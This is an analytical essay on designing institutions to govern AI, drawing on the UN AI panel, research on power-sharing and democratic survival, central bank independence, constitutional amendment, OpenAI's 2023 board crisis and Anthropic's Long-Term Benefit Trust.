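The United Nations avoided the WTO's mistake with its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created without a vote in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Secretary-General proposes the members, and the General Assembly can appoint them by majority vote. In February 2026 the United States objected to the panel, but the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Under a consensus rule, the US objection would probably have left the panel with no members.

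The panel therefore exists, but governments may have agreed to majority appointment because the panel has so little power. It summarises evidence about the non-military uses of AI and isn't allowed to prescribe policy, inspect laboratories or give orders to companies. Its record will show whether a scientific body can function over the objection of the leading AI power, but not whether that country would accept inspectors it had objected to.

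The second body is still a proposal. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway published an appeal asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution". According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the institution should be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. The leaders also called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. Their appeal contains no rule on membership, voting or vetoes.

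The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) records that 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at the launch. They included Australia's Anthony Albanese and the president of the European Commission. Four days later, Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported 26 countries, not including the United States or China. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays reports that Washington opposes international regulation as a threat to innovation and that President Trump has called AI's existential risks a "hoax".

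Two months of diplomacy have produced more appeals, but as of early December 2026 no government has founded the monitoring body, and it has no charter, budget or staff. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wants it to be globally inclusive. According to the account carried by allAfrica (2026), he was asking governments to begin discussions, and he leaves office at the end of December. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that Canada has proposed a "Technology Stability Board" for AI, that an open letter has asked EU leaders to back it, and that the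 EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails, but that it needs the United States and China to take part. The countries that could do best alone have the least reason to accept joint control, which is Horowitz's adoption problem on a larger scale. The traditional way to persuade them is to offer a veto. In 1945 the great powers made their veto in the Security Council a condition of joining the United Nations. Without a similar offer, a new AI body might monitor only countries that build few frontier models. But if those powers could veto every decision, one of them could stop the body from working, as the United States did to the WTO's Appellate Body by blocking appointments to it.

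The founders could guarantee some countries a seat without giving them a veto. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves places on its 35-member board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but the board decides most matters by majority. In June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, although China and Russia voted against. The vote did not secure Iran's cooperation, and Iran suspended its work with the inspectors after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. A majority of the board can find a country in breach, but inspectors can't enter that country's buildings without its consent or a great deal of force.

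For AI, that suggests offering the United States and China permanent seats, and perhaps a veto over new obligations on themselves, while ensuring that no single country can block appointments, budgets or the publication of findings. Officials could stay in post until their successors arrive, and last year's budget could continue until members agree on a new one. Washington and Beijing might refuse even this, and the record of power-sharing doesn't show how much of a veto would change their minds. The choice of whose consent to require will matter most for the power to convene states when a model crosses a threshold. If convening them requires consensus, the developer's country can prevent the meeting.

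## Setting limits on power and choosing who enforces them

A reserved seat or a veto protects a group by giving its leaders a say in decisions. Founders can also protect people by forbidding officeholders to do certain things and having a court or another independent body enforce the ban. Lebanon relies heavily on the first method and Finland on the second.

In *Safeguarding Democracy*, Graham, Miller and Strøm (2017) compared these methods across the world's democracies between 1975 and 2015, when 37 democracies broke down, to find out which methods had made breakdown less likely. They distinguish three kinds of power-sharing. Inclusive power-sharing guarantees places in government, and covers much of what Lijphart recommended. Dispersive power-sharing divides authority among territories, as federalism does. Constraining power-sharing limits what any office-holder may do.

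### From 19 rules to three scores

Their data cover 19 institutions in 180 countries each year from 1975 to 2010. Coders could find most of the answers in a constitution, such as whether it reserves executive posts for particular groups, or whether the highest court can strike down laws. Many of these rules occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate, so the researchers used factor analysis. This technique looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why some variables tend to go together. It gives each variable a "loading" on each quantity, which works roughly like a correlation. The rules fell into three clusters that match the three types. The loadings below come from Graham, Miller and Strøm's *Online Appendix for “Safeguarding Democracy”*.

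| Type | Rules with high loadings | Rules with very low loadings | Countries with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Reserved executive posts (0.77), reserved seats in parliament (0.69), an inclusive army (0.52), mutual veto (0.48) | Grand coalition (0.12) | Bosnia, Cyprus, Lebanon |
| Dispersive | Provincial elections (0.62), tax powers (0.61), education powers (0.60), police powers (0.53) | None | United States, Mexico, India |
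| Constraining | Long terms for senior judges (0.75), judicial powers set out in the constitution (0.73), freedom of religious practice (0.59), judicial review (0.50) | Ban on ethnic parties (0.10) | Finland, Spain, Taiwan, Singapore |

Graham and his co-authors define constraining institutions more broadly than they measure them. They recommend civilian control of the armed forces, and they count electoral commissions and regulatory agencies as constraining institutions. But their only measure of military control is a ban on serving soldiers in parliament, which has a loading of 0.37, and none of the 19 variables covers commissions or regulators. The constraining score mostly measures formal provisions for courts and religious freedom. Citing the study in favour of an independent AI regulator therefore extends its findings to a kind of body it did not measure.

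### What helped democracies last

The study counts a country as a democracy if it elects its government in free and fair elections and most adult men can vote. This narrow definition leaves out courts and rights, so the outcome doesn't contain the supposed cause. A probit model then estimates the chance that a democracy will still be one five years later:

P(survival) = Φ(a + b₁ × inclusive + b₂ × dispersive + b₃ × constraining + controls)

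The expression in brackets is a score, which Φ converts into a probability between 0 and 1 using the normal bell curve. The controls include income, growth, dependence on fuel, ethnic diversity, past breakdowns and how democratic the neighbouring countries are. Governments in trouble often reform in a hurry, so without the five-year gap, a reform made months before a coup could look like its cause.

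The estimate for b₃ is 0.44, while b₁ and b₂ are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The average democracy had a 95.1 per cent chance of surviving five years, which corresponds to a score of about 1.65. Increasing constraining power-sharing by one standard deviation raises the score by roughly 0.3, to 1.96, which corresponds to a 97.5 per cent chance of survival. The risk of breakdown therefore falls by about half, from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent.

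All three types of power-sharing affected the survival of democracies that had ended a civil war within the previous ten years. Going from a low level (the 10th percentile) of constraining power-sharing to a high one (the 90th) raised the chance of survival by 20.9 per cent. The same increase in inclusive power-sharing raised it by 8.3 per cent, while in dispersive power-sharing it lowered it by 19.7 per cent. In countries that had ever had an ethnic war, a similar increase in dispersive power-sharing cut democracy's chance of surviving five years from 95.7 to 61.9 per cent.

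Graham and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that a democracy lasts only if three groups cooperate. Election winners must not abuse their power, losers must accept defeat, and outsiders such as the army and ordinary citizens must keep supporting the system. Constraints encourage all three to cooperate, because people have less reason to fear a rival government when their religion, property and chance to compete in the next election are safe under it.

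Inclusive rules mainly reassure leaders, which is urgent just after a war, when leaders still have weapons and experienced fighters. In a peaceful country, this reassurance is less valuable and the drawbacks matter more, since the rules make it harder for voters to remove anyone from office and for new groups to enter government. Federalism gives regional leaders their own taxes, and sometimes their own police, while some of them are still deciding whether to fight. According to the article, only four of the 11 ethnically defined federations in modern history were still united in 2005.

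The ways democracies ended fit this explanation reasonably well. There were 21 military coups, eight seizures of power by elected leaders and eight breakdowns through civil war or violent protest. Constraining rules were associated with fewer coups and fewer violent breakdowns, and inclusive rules with fewer seizures of power by elected leaders. Dispersive rules were associated with fewer coups but more violent breakdowns. This evidence is suggestive at best, because two of the three categories have only eight cases each.

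The benefit of inclusion after wars is also less certain than its size suggests. The estimate rests on 31 separate periods of democracy, and only two post-war democracies with above-average inclusion broke down, Lebanon in 1976 and Pakistan in 1999. When the researchers added countries still at war, the effect narrowly lost statistical significance in two of their three models. The effect of constraint was much more consistent, and was significant in all ten of the difficult settings they tested, including poor, new and ethnically divided democracies. Those ten samples cover very different conditions, but they overlap heavily, so the results are far from independent. If the relationship is causal, constraint is the only one of the three that is a robust design choice.

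Legislative constraints on the executive, which were measured separately, had no effect on how long democracy survived. The kind of limit imposed by a court that protects election losers was associated with longer-lasting democracy, but the kind imposed by a party that can block the budget was not.

Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) similarly found, in *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, that only constraining institutions made civil wars less likely to start or recur. They argue that the other types focus on political elites, while constraints such as civil liberties and independent courts protect the ordinary people whom a rebel leader would need to recruit. The two studies share authors and draw on the same data project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

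An analysis in The American Prospect (2012) finds that institutions in general do not systematically determine which ethnic groups share power and have little direct effect on armed conflict. Bormann and colleagues, by contrast, found that formal rules do change who holds power. Neither analysis included courts among the rules it tested most directly for power-sharing, so the 2012 result applies more to rules about seats and federalism than to limits on power.

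### Whether courts cause stability or accompany it

Rulers who intend to leave office after losing an election give up little by accepting an independent court, so they are more likely to accept one than rulers who intend to stay. Strong courts could therefore be common in stable democracies because the leaders there were already willing to obey rules. This concern is more serious because *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, the paper by Strøm, Gates and colleagues that introduced the data, found that constraining institutions were comparatively rare in countries with current or recent civil wars and highly correlated with electoral democracy.

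Graham and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They added controls for civil liberties and for a country's general level of democracy, and the coefficient on constraint fell only from 0.44 to between 0.36 and 0.39. They also used instrumental variables, which influence an institution but can affect the outcome only through that institution. Researchers use these variables to predict the institution, then test whether the predicted part is related to the outcome. This leaves out differences that come from leaders' intentions.

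The instruments for constraining rules were English common law, colonial history and how long a centralised state had controlled the territory. Former British colonies, for example, often inherited stronger courts for reasons unrelated to their present leaders' plans. Land area, mountains and population density predicted dispersive rules, and the former coloniser's own style of government predicted inclusive ones. With these instruments, the estimated effect of constraining rules hardly changed, and inclusive rules still helped after civil wars. Dispersive rules did even more harm in countries with recent wars, though they did some good in peaceful ones.

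The instruments predict the institutions well, but they probably affect democratic survival in other ways too. British rule also left behind civil services, parliaments and schools, any of which could have helped a democracy last even if courts had no effect. So the test makes it less likely that today's leaders explain the whole result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of courts.

Courts probably do add to stability, but mostly where people outside the court are ready to act on its rulings. Kenya's constitution of 1969 gave senior judges tenure until retirement, but Graham and colleagues note that the court was often unable or unwilling to stop presidents from breaking the constitution. President Daniel arap Moi removed the judges' security of tenure in 1988 and restored it in 1990. In 2017, under a newer constitution, the Supreme Court annulled a presidential election that the sitting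 president had apparently won. By then Kenya had an organised opposition that could bring the case and campaign on the ruling. Ukraine's supreme court also annulled a presidential election in December 2004, while hundreds of thousands of protesters were on the streets. The decision gave them a precise demand, and their protests made the ruling harder to ignore.

### What makes a limit hold

Appointment comes first, because whoever chooses an enforcement body's members can often avoid fighting it. After winning two thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party changed the nomination rules for the constitutional court so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement, and then enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. Staggered terms and rules that require votes from more than one party slow this down. Requiring cross-party votes can also leave seats empty, as it did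 with Tunisia's constitutional court, so such rules need a fallback for deadlocks.

Formal job security does little to protect an enforcer whom the person under scrutiny can still dismiss. Inspectors general are the internal watchdogs of American government departments, and the law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing one. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them overnight. A judge ruled in September that this had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because the president could then have given notice and dismissed them again. A ban on removal should therefore come with a remedy, such as automatic reinstatement until a court has heard the case.

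An enforcer's funding can also be a weak point, even when it doesn't depend on annual votes, because whoever has the power to request the money can decline to do so. Congress arranged for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices American lenders, to draw its budget from the Federal Reserve, which protected it from hostile legislators. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom the White House had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

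Enforcers also need information about the organisation they oversee. From 2010 the FBI withheld some records from the Justice Department's inspector general, although the law already gave the inspector general a right to all of them, and Congress had to pass another law in 2016 to settle the dispute. A right to "relevant" information is likely to cause similar disputes, because the organisation under scrutiny usually decides first what is relevant. Direct access to records, or a penalty for delay, reduces that risk.

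Finally, courts and inspectors need the support of others to enforce limits on power. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a constitution restrains rulers when citizens agree on what counts as a violation and react together. If they disagree about what the limits are, a ruler can violate them with the support of one group against another. Clear limits are therefore easier to defend than vague ones. For example, outsiders can more easily tell when to protest if the regulator must publish every serious incident report within 90 days than if it must only "promote transparency".

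### Central banks as a test

Central banks are a favourable case for this approach. Their governors often have long terms and protection from dismissal, and the banks earn their own income, employ their own economists and have powerful allies in finance. Their success is also easy to measure. Politicians are tempted to keep interest rates low before an election. Businesses and workers come to expect this, so businesses raise prices and workers demand higher wages in advance, and inflation rises with no lasting gain in jobs. A central bank that can resist political pressure should prevent this.

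Early evidence seemed to confirm that independent central banks keep inflation lower. In a 1993 paper, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3 per cent. Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent, averaged about 8 per cent. Countries with more independent central banks did not have visibly slower growth or higher unemployment.

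A year earlier, a wider comparison by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti had scored the central bank laws of 72 countries for independence. It found that greater legal independence went with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors were actually replaced was a better predictor of inflation. Argentina's governors, for example, lasted about a year on average, regardless of their legal term.

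Adam Posen raised a deeper objection in the mid-1990s. He argued that banks and other lenders lose from inflation, so where they are politically strong they obtain both low inflation and an independent central bank. Once he accounted for this opposition to inflation, independence no longer predicted lower inflation. A reform can also easily get too much credit for changes that began before it. New Zealand's law on central bank independence took effect in 1990, but inflation had already fallen from nearly 16 per cent in 1987 to about 6 per cent in 1989. The law may well have helped with the further fall to about 1 per cent by 1992.

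Later research gives more support to central bank independence, though it doesn't settle the matter. Christopher Crowe and Ellen Meade looked at changes within countries, which removes lasting national differences such as German attitudes to inflation, and found in 2008 that more independence went with lower inflation. In the same year, Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors found that reforms worked mainly in countries with moderate limits on executive power. Politicians got round the new law where those limits were weak, and policy was already fairly good where they were strong. Zimbabwe, for example, strengthened its central bank's legal position in 1995 but had hyperinflation by 2008. However, Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found a benefit even in the less democratic ones, though a smaller one.

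Turkey's central bank lost its protection from political pressure even though the law granting it autonomy remained in place. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 85 per cent in October 2022.

Legal independence for central banks probably lowers inflation in most countries, but how much depends heavily on whether the government obeys other laws. It is not a robust choice, because researchers disagree about its effect in the countries where governments are hardest to restrain. This is discouraging for designers of AI regulators, because those regulators will have no monthly measure of safety comparable to the inflation rate, and no equivalent of the banking industry, which wants central banks to succeed.

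### Rights that have an organisation behind them

Posen's lenders were outside supporters with money and lawyers. The legal scholars Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg found that such supporters also matter for constitutional rights. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016), they compared the constitutions of 186 countries with measures of how governments behaved, looking at six political rights. Governments tended to respect the rights to form trade unions and political parties more where the constitution protected them, but this was not true of rights that people exercise alone, such as free speech. Their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) finds that constitutional protection also makes a difference for religious freedom, and that bans on torture make little difference.

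Their explanation is that organisations can fight back more easily than individuals. A prisoner who suffers torture has a strong claim but little money, few allies and often no way to reach the public. A union whose officials go to prison still has members, funds, lawyers and the ability to strike. It also has a continuing interest in defending the right to organise, because it could not exist without that right. Giving people a right to organise therefore creates or strengthens a body that will defend it.

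Selection is a problem here too, since countries with strong unions are more likely to write union rights into their constitutions. Chilton and Versteeg use several statistical methods to compare similar countries, but no method can fully measure how strong a union movement was beforehand. The mechanism is still plausible, and they claim only that organised rights act as speed bumps, which slow a determined government without stopping it. The Jehovah's Witnesses fought Russian restrictions in court for years and won a judgment at the European Court of Human Rights in 2010, but Russia banned them nationwide in 2017.

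In a 2018 article, the same two scholars found that strong courts did little to improve respect for constitutional rights. This finding and the finding that constraining institutions help democracies to last can both hold, because they concern different outcomes. A court might fail to protect most prisoners and still reassure a defeated party that there will be another election.

A designer can apply this by checking whether the people who would notice a violation also have the resources to fight it. When an AI company promises to benefit humanity, the beneficiaries are nearly everyone, and they are not organised. The company's employees, investors and suppliers are few, well informed and rich.

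### OpenAI's board in November 2023 and afterwards

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money, capped investors' profits and left the nonprofit's board in control. The board's legal duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and the company warned investors in an operating agreement to think of their money as something like a donation. On paper this was an unusually strong limit, because the board chose its own members, could dismiss the chief executive and owed no duty to investors.

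On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within three days Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company and supplied its computers, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many owned shares that they were about to sell in a deal valuing the company at $86 billion. After five days the board agreed to reinstate Altman, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left.

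Nobody seriously disputed that OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman. But the company's money and computers came from Microsoft, its staff could leave together, and the board had no outside supporters prepared to act. The board was also short of information. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in 2024 that it had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate accounts of safety procedures.

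OpenAI gave a different account. A law firm's review for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The old board also weakened its position by explaining so little. Employees who might have accepted a documented case against Altman had almost no reason to put their jobs and shares at risk. The episode therefore shows that a board can lose even when it holds every legal power, but not that this board was bound to lose.

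In OpenAI's later restructuring, the enforcers had more practical power: the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal authority over the nonprofit's assets. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, which is allowed to weigh a public purpose against profit, and ending the nonprofit's control over it. Former employees and a coalition of charities objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

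OpenAI's restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model, and directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. OpenAI argued that ordinary shares would let it raise the money it needed and would make the foundation one of the richest charities in the world.

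Critics replied that the nonprofit had given up its claim to all profits above the old cap, and that nearly the same people sat on both boards. The overlap is the more serious weakness for enforcement, because directors would have to overrule a decision they had just made on the other board. By contrast, the state officials own no shares in OpenAI and do not depend on it for money or computers. They got a better result for the nonprofit than its own board had managed in 2023.

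### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, tried to give the job of enforcing limits to people who would not profit from the company's growth. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue a stated mission alongside shareholders' financial interests. But shareholders normally elect the directors, so Anthropic created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to a trust. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust has five trustees, who are insulated from any financial interest in the company. Their power to elect and remove directors grew in stages as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.

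By October 2026 the trust could fill four of the seven board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists its appointees as the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell and the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. The fourth seat was empty. The company's charter therefore let the trust choose a majority of the board, but its appointees made up only half of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

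Anthropic then sold shares to the public, and its new rules gave more power to its founders as well. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, sets out how the parts fit together:

- The trust elects a majority of the directors.
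- The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on certain matters, including the election of the other directors and shareholder proposals generally.
- Once most of the founders have left and their special shares are gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower.
- If the Class T share passes to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors must still follow the provisions on public benefit.

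Anthropic argues that these rules protect its mission from investors. Its filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says that some provisions preserve flexibility in case circumstances change. Anthropic also says that the trust advises the board and leadership as well as choosing directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can also stop some company decisions, but calls the trust opaque.

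Critics doubt that the trust could prevail against the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but loops found no provision for this in the company's charter, so it is presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) says the filing leaves the company "wiggle room" on its public commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the stock market listing to put more pressure on the whole structure.

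The trustees choose their own successors, as the members of OpenAI's old board did. The trust is stronger than that board in one respect, which is that the trustees can replace directors without working beside the chief executive every day. It is no better protected against a staff walkout, and the company's financial commitments are much larger. Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that two of the company's suppliers bought shares in November, Google about $10 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion. If the board delayed a profitable model, the company would still owe its suppliers, and some of them would also be shareholders disappointed by the delay.

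As a side effect, the trust's control makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from the requirement to have a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. By contrast, the trust appointed both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell.

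Outside enforcement is also weak. Under Delaware law, the people a public benefit corporation promises to help cannot sue it for neglecting them. Only shareholders can, and at a listed company they need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The listing has therefore increased the number of investors who could sue.

The trust has not yet had a public conflict with the founders like the one at OpenAI, so forecasts of how it would fare rest on the documents and the incentives of everyone involved. Publishing the trust agreement would let outsiders see who can overrule the trustees and how many votes that takes. A deadline for filling empty seats would also help, because a single vacancy currently turns the trust's majority into a tie that the chief executive can break.

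## Deciding how the design can be changed

If a large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change its Long-Term Benefit Trust, the trust cannot restrain anyone who controls that majority. Every designer has to decide how hard the rules should be to change. When change is too easy, the people whom a rule restrains can remove it, as Fidesz did in Hungary, but making change too hard makes the designers' mistakes permanent.

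Designers make mistakes, even about their own interests. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, give an example from Taiwan. In the 1990s the opposition Democratic Progressive Party pushed for limits on the president because it expected to do better in parliamentary elections. In 2000 it won the presidency and had to govern under the limits it had demanded.

People can use the same amendment procedure to correct a mistake or to remove a safeguard. A designer can still make it easier to correct mistakes than to remove safeguards by choosing who has to agree to an amendment, how long people have to wait for it and which parts of the design they may change.

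### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, recorded the new constitutions of almost every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They found 792. Countries had replaced 518 of these and suspended 82, leaving 192 in force. They called a change an amendment if politicians followed the constitution's own procedure, and a replacement if they did not.

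The average constitution lasted 17 years. About 7 per cent lasted less than two years, half had ended by year 18, and only 19 per cent reached 50 years. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, but about 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a later book by the same researchers, puts the median at 19 years.

Their explanation starts with a leader who wants to do something the constitution forbids. The leader can obey, amend the constitution or replace it. Replacement is less likely if other people would resist it and if the constitution is easy to amend. In 1937 Getúlio Vargas, who could not stand for re-election under Brazil's constitution, declared it void and wrote another. In the 1990s presidents of Brazil and Argentina faced similar limits, had them amended and stood again. Both constitutions survived.

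These cases also show that lifespan is a flawed measure of a constitution's success. The loss of their term limits helped the later constitutions survive. A designer who cares about a particular limit could be worse off with a constitution that lasts because leaders can easily change it.

The researchers tested three features that a designer can control:

- **Flexibility.** They estimated how likely an amendment would be in any year, given a country's formal procedure and average values for everything else. If that likelihood was one standard deviation above the mean, a constitution had a 70 per cent chance of reaching 50. If it was one standard deviation below, the chance was 13 per cent. In their model, this means that the rigid constitution runs nearly six times the risk of dying at any given age.
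- **Inclusion.** Constitutions lasted longer if voters approved them in a referendum or elected a convention to do so, but only in democracies.
- **Detail.** The researchers expected long constitutions to be brittle, but these lasted slightly longer than short ones. Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, suggest that detail shows the parties could agree, makes the rules clearer in a crisis and gives interest groups a reason to defend them.

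Norway's constitution of 1814 is their model. Norwegians have made 316 amendments to it, in 67 years, and turned a monarchy into a parliamentary democracy without replacing the constitution. One parliament proposes an amendment, and a parliament elected later must approve it by a two-thirds majority. This favours correcting the constitution over sabotaging it, because a party that wants to entrench itself has to announce its plan and then face the voters.

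The most obvious exception is the American constitution, which is the oldest still in force and very hard to amend. Trust could also explain part of the pattern, since politicians who trust one another may choose easier amendment procedures and have less reason to replace the constitution. Flexibility is a promising design choice, but the evidence that it makes institutions last comes mostly from one dataset, and two of the three researchers later questioned a step in the argument.

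### Whether amendment rules affect amendments

If easy procedures help constitutions survive by allowing amendments, they should also lead to more amendments. The American political scientist Donald Lutz thought they did. In *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment* (1994), he examined every amendment in the 50 American states since 1776 and then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. Constitutions were amended more often when they were long and the procedure was easy, and an equation with these two variables came close to the actual national rates. Length plausibly matters because a long document contains more provisions that can go out of date.

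In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), however, Ginsburg and Melton found that formal rules predicted amendments less well than "amendment culture", or shared attitudes about whether amending is desirable. They had no surveys of those attitudes, so they estimated them from the rate at which a country had amended its previous constitution.

That measure is questionable. *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake, Cozza and colleagues, 2023) points out that countries often keep the same amendment rule when they replace a constitution. The old constitution's amendment rate may therefore reflect the rule as much as the culture. *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?* (Tarabar and Young, 2019) used separate measures of national culture and also found links with amendment rates. But those measures come from surveys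 of IBM employees in the 1960s and 1970s.

Amendment difficulty is no easier to measure than culture. Researchers have built several indexes of how hard constitutions are to amend, but most agree poorly with one another, and one pair is negatively correlated.

In *Changing the Rules* (2025), George Tsebelis offers a plausible way to reconcile the findings. His chapter *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate* compares 103 democracies and finds that important amendments were reliably rare under strict rules, while under lenient rules some countries amended often and others hardly ever. An index of difficulty therefore predicts the average amendment rate poorly. India and Spain both have fairly lenient rules, for example, but India amends its constitution more than ten times as often. Blake and colleagues attribute part of such differences to civic activism and trust in politicians, which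 make it easier to build a coalition for change.

Strict rules therefore have a more predictable effect than lenient ones, because they directly increase the number of people who can block a change. Lenient rules lead to changes only if somebody proposes them. A founder who wants mistakes corrected should give some person or body the duty to look for them, as well as a procedure for fixing them.

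### Reforms that other reforms soon followed

Most countries can change their electoral laws more easily than their constitutions, and they often do. Lago and Martínez i Coma report that, excluding elections during transitions to democracy, 41 of the 68 European reforms (60 per cent) in Renwick's data from 1945 to 2009 were followed by another within ten years.

The 60 per cent figure is approximate. The same count, 41, is given for all 84 reforms, including the 16 transitional ones, which can be right only if none of those 16 led to another reform within a decade. If some did, the true share is below 60 per cent. But reforms made after 1999 had less than ten years to lead to another before the data ended, which lowers the figure.

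A second reform soon after the first could mean that politicians had learned from the first, that a new government was manipulating the rules, or that the first reform had failed. In France, the right restored the two-round system in 1986, a year after the Socialists had replaced it. Party interest explains these two reforms better than learning. The explanations can also overlap, since Poland's parties learned from each reform how to manipulate the next one better.

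Outright failure probably explains only a minority of the repeat reforms, because most of the reforms changed proportionality as intended. Party interest and disappointment with the behavioural effects are more likely explanations. Lago and Martínez i Coma note that reforms cluster in the same countries, probably because the law is easier to change there. The 41 cases show that electoral rules are often unstable, but not that countries were getting closer to a good set of rules. To find out whether they were, researchers would need to record who held power at each change, what reasons they gave and whether the second reform reversed the first.

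### Building in a chance to correct

Founders who expect to make mistakes can prepare for them in several ways, which differ mainly in what happens if later politicians do nothing.

| Method | If nobody acts | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Leave details to later law | The gap stays open | Legislators never fill it |
| Set a time limit | The rule ends | Protection ends while people still need it |
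| Schedule a review | The rule stays | People who benefit from the rule run the review |
| Redesign after a failure | The rule stays until the failure | The harm comes first |

Constitutions commonly leave details to later law. Ginsburg and Dixon checked 981 constitutions for clauses that explicitly left any of 120 topics to ordinary legislation, and 59 per cent had at least one. Each additional clause was associated with about a 5 per cent lower risk that the constitution would end. This may partly be because drafters who already trusted future legislators left more to them. But it is credible that leaving details to later law helps a constitution last, because founders can agree that a subject needs a rule before they agree on the rule, and a later parliament will know more than they do.

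South Africa's 1996 constitution, for example, requires the state to help citizens gain access to land but leaves the method to legislation. The government later shifted its grants from poor individuals towards larger groups and black commercial farmers without amending the constitution. This flexibility did not ensure that the change was an improvement, and many supporters of land reform criticised it. AI laws will need frequent adjustment (the EU has already revised its AI Act's timetable), so it is attractive to leave details such as compute thresholds to rules that are easier to change.

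Time limits suit protections that people need only during a transition. South Africa's interim constitution, in force from 1994, entitled every party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly to cabinet posts, but only for five years. It also gave the new parliament two years to write a permanent constitution, which needed a two-thirds majority and had to satisfy 34 principles agreed beforehand. The National Party, which had governed under apartheid, left the cabinet in June 1996. The Constitutional Court rejected the first text of the permanent constitution that September. In December it approved a revised text, which did not renew the guarantee of cabinet posts.

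Bosnia's guarantees had no such end date, and the groups that benefit from them have kept them for three decades. South Africa's expiry date looks better given Graham and colleagues' finding that guaranteed places help democracy mainly in the years after a war. It was also risky for the white minority, which gave up its guarantee before knowing how a future majority would behave. Constitutional courts and protected rights made that risk more acceptable.

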